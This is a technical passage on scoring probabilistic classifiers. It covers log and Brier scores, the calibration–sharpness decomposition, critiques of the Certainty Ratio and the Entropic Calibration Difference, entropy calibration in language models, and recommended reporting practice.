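Here yₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. The average log score over a test set is the cross-entropy. The table gives both scores for forecasts A and B, which have the same leading class.

| True class | Log, A | Log, B | Brier, A | Brier, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
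| The leading class | 0.511 | 0.511 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| A's rival | 0.92 | 3.11 | 0.72 | 1.29 |
| One of the other eight | Infinite | 3.11 | 1.52 | 1.29 |

The log score depends only on the probability of the true class, so A and B tie when the leading class is correct. The Brier score also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. As with the Gini index, squaring makes small probabilities contribute little, so B scores better when the leading class is correct. A scores much better on both rules if its rival is the true class, and worse on both if the true class is one of the eight classes with zero probability under A. A's infinite log score in the last row would be 6.9 if each of its zeros were one in a thousand.

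Averaged over all inputs, the first classifier has a log score of 0.67 and a Brier score of 0.48, and the second has 1.55 and 0.62. These equal the entropies and Gini indexes of A and B. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) explain the match in *Rethinking Early Stopping*. Every proper score has its own measure of spread, which equals the average score of a forecast whose probabilities are right. This measure is entropy for the log score and the Gini index for the Brier score. Spread therefore indicates how well a classifier would score if its probabilities were right, which may differ from its actual score.

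### Calibration and sharpness

A third classifier gives forecasts shaped like A but chooses the rival badly. Its label is right 60 percent of the time, and when it is wrong, each of the other nine classes is equally likely to be the true one. Its accuracy, ECE and entropy match the first classifier's, but its Brier score is 0.76, worse than the second classifier's.

A standard formula shows where the difference comes from. For any proper score,

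average score = miscalibration − sharpness + uncertainty

To calculate the terms, a researcher groups the inputs by forecast and finds how often each class occurs in each group. Miscalibration is the average distance between a group's forecast and its class frequencies. Sharpness is the average distance between a group's class frequencies and those of the whole dataset. For the Brier score, both are squared distances. Uncertainty is the score of a constant forecast that gives each class its overall frequency, so it depends only on the data.

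| Classifier | Brier score | Miscalibration | Sharpness | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.48 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Second | 0.62 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Third | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Constant forecast of 0.1 per class | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

ECE does not detect the third classifier's miscalibration, which is a failure of full-vector calibration. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (Gruber, 2024) explains that the calibration term measures such failures. By contrast, the constant forecast is perfectly calibrated but has no sharpness.

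In weather forecasting and statistics, "sharpness" has a slightly different meaning. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, use it for how concentrated the forecasts themselves are, and recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. The third classifier is as sharp as the first in this sense, but only as sharp as the second in the formula's sense, because its forecasts separate the true classes no better than the second's. The two senses agree when the probabilities are right, so a narrow spread counts in a classifier's favor only if the classifier is also calibrated. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) traces this principle to DeGroot and Fienberg (1983).

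Berta and colleagues prove that the best possible adjustment of a classifier's probability vectors would remove the miscalibration part of its score and leave the rest. Replacing the third classifier's vectors with ones shaped like B would make it as good as the second, but no adjustment of its vectors could make it as good as the first. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) makes the related point that when a classifier reduces an input to a score, recalibration cannot recover any useful information lost in that step, and calibration checks cannot detect the loss.

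Recalibration can even make a classifier worse. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) reexamined an experiment by Gupta and Ramdas, who had recommended correcting each class separately with histogram binning, without rescaling the results to sum to 1. The table gives averages over seven networks, with Resin's figures converted from averages over classes to sums to match the scale used above.

| Data and method | Brier score | Miscalibration | Sharpness | Accuracy |
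|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no correction | 0.078 | 0.006 | 0.828 | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10, binning | 0.183 | 0.001 | 0.718 | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-10, smoothed isotonic regression | 0.076 | 0.005 | 0.828 | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-100, no correction | 0.327 | 0.039 | 0.702 | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-100, binning | 0.865 | 0.003 | 0.128 | 48.3% |
| CIFAR-100, smoothed isotonic regression | 0.320 | 0.033 | 0.703 | 77.3% |

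Binning nearly eliminated the measured miscalibration, but it more than doubled both the Brier score and the number of errors. Someone choosing by calibration error alone would have picked the worst method in the table. Smoothed isotonic regression with rescaling improved calibration only slightly but kept all the sharpness.

These figures from Resin measure classwise miscalibration. Another version of the split, which tests full-vector calibration, attributed much more of binning's poor score to miscalibration. The size of each term therefore depends on how a researcher estimates the true frequencies. The total score does not, because calculating it requires only the forecasts and the true labels.

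The split can also help decide when to stop training. Berta and colleagues found that miscalibration and the rest of the loss are lowest at different times, so stopping when the total loss is lowest is a compromise. They propose stopping when the loss after temperature scaling is lowest and then recalibrating the network. This gave a lower final loss on several kinds of data and network.

### The probabilistic confusion matrix

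Other researchers have tried to include spread by changing the confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each true class receives each label. *The Certainty Ratio Cρ* (Aguilar-Ruiz, 2024) adds up probabilities instead of counting labels. A worked example in the paper has six inputs and three unnamed classes, called cat, dog and rabbit here.

| True class | Probability of cat | Probability of dog | Probability of rabbit | Label |
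|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | Cat |
| Cat | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | Cat |
| Cat | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Cat |
| Dog | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Cat |
| Dog | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | Dog |
| Rabbit | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Dog |

Adding the rows with the same true class gives the probabilistic confusion matrix. Aguilar–Ruiz then splits each cell into certain and uncertain parts. The certain part comes from top-class probabilities, and the uncertain part comes from all the others. The matrix below shows the certain part first in each cell.

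| True class | Cat | Dog | Rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.3 + 0 | 0 + 0.2 | 0 + 0.5 |
| Dog | 0.4 + 0.1 | 0.8 + 0.3 | 0 + 0.4 |
| Rabbit | 0 + 0 | 0.9 + 0 | 0 + 0.1 |

The ordinary accuracy is 4/6, or 0.67. The probabilistic accuracy is the sum of the diagonal divided by the number of inputs, 3.5/6, or 0.58. The certain parts add up to 4.4, of which 3.1 is on the diagonal, for an accuracy of 0.705. The uncertain parts add up to 1.6, of which 0.4 is on the diagonal, for an accuracy of 0.25. The Certainty Ratio compares the two:

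Certainty Ratio = certain accuracy / (certain accuracy + uncertain accuracy)

The ratio is 0.705 / 0.955 = 0.74. Aguilar–Ruiz takes this to mean that about 74 percent of the classifier's performance comes from certainty, and regards a high ratio as a sign of reliable predictions.

The paper reports results for four types of classifier on 21 public datasets with 2 to 15 classes. A decision tree assigns a class by applying a series of tests to the input, and a random forest averages many such trees. The nearest-neighbor method uses the three most similar training examples, and naive Bayes combines the evidence from each input variable as if the variables were independent within each class.

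| Classifier | Accuracy | Probabilistic accuracy | Certain accuracy | Uncertain accuracy | Certainty Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.856 | 0.761 | 0.877 | 0.189 | 81.9% |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.809 | 0.783 | 0.829 | 0.304 | 73.5% |
| Decision tree | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.800 | 0.058 | 96.2% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.709 | 0.689 | 0.723 | 0.390 | 65.8% |

Aguilar–Ruiz concludes that the decision tree is the most reliable of the four, although the random forest labels more inputs correctly.

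### What the Certainty Ratio rewards

Probabilistic accuracy, the average probability given to the true class, is not a proper score. If one class is correct 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent, an honest forecast of 0.6 and 0.4 has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Claiming certainty in the first class raises the expected score to 0.60, so the measure rewards false certainty. The same claim would worsen the expected Brier score from 0.48 to 0.80 and make the expected log score infinite.

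The honest result of 0.52 is 1 minus the forecast's Gini index. As in the discussion of DOCTOR, this result applies to a classifier that draws its label at random, not one that always gives its top label.

The Certainty Ratio has the same fault in a more extreme form. For the honest forecast in the same example, the certain accuracy is 0.6 and the uncertain accuracy is 0.4, so the ratio is 0.60. Stating 0.99 and 0.01 instead leaves the ratio at 0.60, because each accuracy is a share of its own total. At exactly 1 and 0, no uncertain probability is left, so the uncertain accuracy is zero divided by zero. The published tables list the uncertain accuracy as zero in such cases, which makes the ratio jump to 1.

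This explains the decision tree's result. A tree that splits the training examples until each group has a single class gives only probabilities of 0 and 1. The trees had a ratio of 100 percent on 18 of the 21 datasets. One of these was a hepatitis C dataset with four classes, on which the tree was right only 25.8 percent of the time, about as often as random guessing. When every forecast gives one class a probability of 1, the Brier score is twice the error rate, or 1.48 here. Forecasting 0.25 for each class would have scored 0.75.

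Aguilar–Ruiz presents the ratio as a complement to calibration, since a well-calibrated classifier can still make many uncertain predictions. Checking calibration as well would indeed expose the hepatitis tree. But the ratio can also mislead when calibration is perfect:

| Classifier | Full-vector calibration | Brier score | Certainty Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, with forecasts like A | Yes | 0.48 | 60% |
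| Second, with forecasts like B | Yes | 0.62 | 93% |
| Third, with badly chosen rivals | No | 0.76 | 93% |

The first classifier has the lowest ratio because its remaining probability is on the true class whenever its label is wrong. The ratio treats this success as uncertain accuracy and falls as a result. More classes can also raise the ratio, because each rival class tends to get a smaller share of the remaining probability. The random forest had its highest ratio, 97.3 percent, on a dataset of spoken vowels with 11 classes, even though it gave the true class an average probability of only 0.70.

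The problem also occurs with two classes. Suppose one calibrated classifier always gives a top-class probability of 0.75, while another gives 0.6 for half the inputs and 0.9 for the rest. Both are right 75 percent of the time, but only the second separates easy inputs from hard ones. The second has a better Brier score (0.33 against 0.375) but a worse ratio (70 percent against 75). The ratio is therefore not a sound basis for choosing a classifier, though the matrix can still show which classes receive probability from which others.

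### The Entropic Calibration Difference

Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025), in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, use spread to find out whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident. Their Entropic Calibration Difference (ECD) subtracts the entropy of each forecast from its log score and averages the results:

ECD = average of (−log p(true class) − entropy)

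If the probabilities are right, the average log score equals the average entropy and the ECD is zero. A positive value means the classifier did worse than its probabilities implied, which indicates overconfidence. A negative value indicates underconfidence. The table gives examples with two classes.

| Probability given to one class | How often it is the true class | Log score | Entropy | ECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
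| 0.6 | 60% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 60% | 0.98 | 0.33 | +0.66 |
| 0.6 | 90% | 0.55 | 0.67 | −0.12 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same gap of 0.3 between probability and frequency, but overconfidence changes the ECD more than five times as much as underconfidence does. Sumler and colleagues intend this, because they consider a confident mistake more dangerous than excessive caution. The last row shows a weakness of the ECD, which is always zero for a flat forecast, however uninformative the forecast is.

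The ECD can detect errors that the ECE misses. The third classifier has an ECE of zero, but its ECD is about +2.1 if each of A's zeros is taken as 0.001. Sumler and colleagues found an example in data on telephone customers who might cancel their contracts. A test based on the ECE showed no significant miscalibration in their two-class network, but the ECD was 0.042, above the threshold of 0.024 for significant overconfidence. The network was overconfident mainly in its higher probabilities.

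Overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others, since the ECD averages positive and negative values. With the errors in the second and third rows of the table, a classifier that was overconfident on 16 percent of inputs and underconfident on the rest would have an ECD close to zero. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids this by measuring the two kinds of error separately.

For more than two classes, Sumler and colleagues also suggest a shortcut that uses only p, the probability of the true class:

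(p − 1) × log(p / (1 − p))

The shortcut does not preserve the main property of the ECD. Under exact calibration, it averages zero for forecasts like A but +1.08 for forecasts like B, so a widely spread remainder registers as overconfidence. The paper's multi-class experiments appear to use the shortcut, since the threshold for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet was 4.13, far above what chance should produce with the full formula. The paper sets each threshold by simulating calibrated labels, which partly corrects the problem, but the raw scores are not comparable between datasets. The full formula works with any number of classes and is just as easy to calculate.

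In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) similarly compare the entropy of the text a model generates with its log score on human text. Too much entropy tends to make the generated text incoherent, and too little makes it repetitive. In models trained only to predict text, entropy per token rose as the text got longer, while the log score on human text stayed level or fell slightly. Small errors accumulate because the model continues from its own output.

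Larger models, with up to about 70 billion parameters, had nearly the same problem on encyclopedia articles and stories, but improved moderately on computer code. Training models to follow instructions lowered their entropy but worsened their log score, and the largest of these models had too little entropy. Cao and colleagues prove that a procedure can in principle lower entropy without worsening the log score, but theirs is impractical.

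### What to report about a classifier

No single figure covers accuracy, calibration and sharpness, so a report on a classifier should list several, with enough detail for readers to interpret them.

| Figure | Details to give with it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The number of classes and how common each one is |
| Average log score and Brier score | The scores of a constant forecast that uses the class frequencies, and how the log score treats zero probabilities |
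| The same two scores after recalibration | The method and the number of held-out examples |
| Calibration error for the top class | The bins, and separate errors for any other class that affects a decision |
| Average entropy | The average log score beside it, and the sign of the difference |
| Error rate at several levels of coverage | The confidence score and the temperature |

The improvement in the log and Brier scores after recalibration estimates miscalibration. Engineers who will recalibrate the classifiers anyway can compare them more fairly on the recalibrated scores, but users who cannot recalibrate should compare the original scores. If the classifier will be used on unfamiliar data, such as another hospital's patients, the report should repeat every figure on data of that kind.
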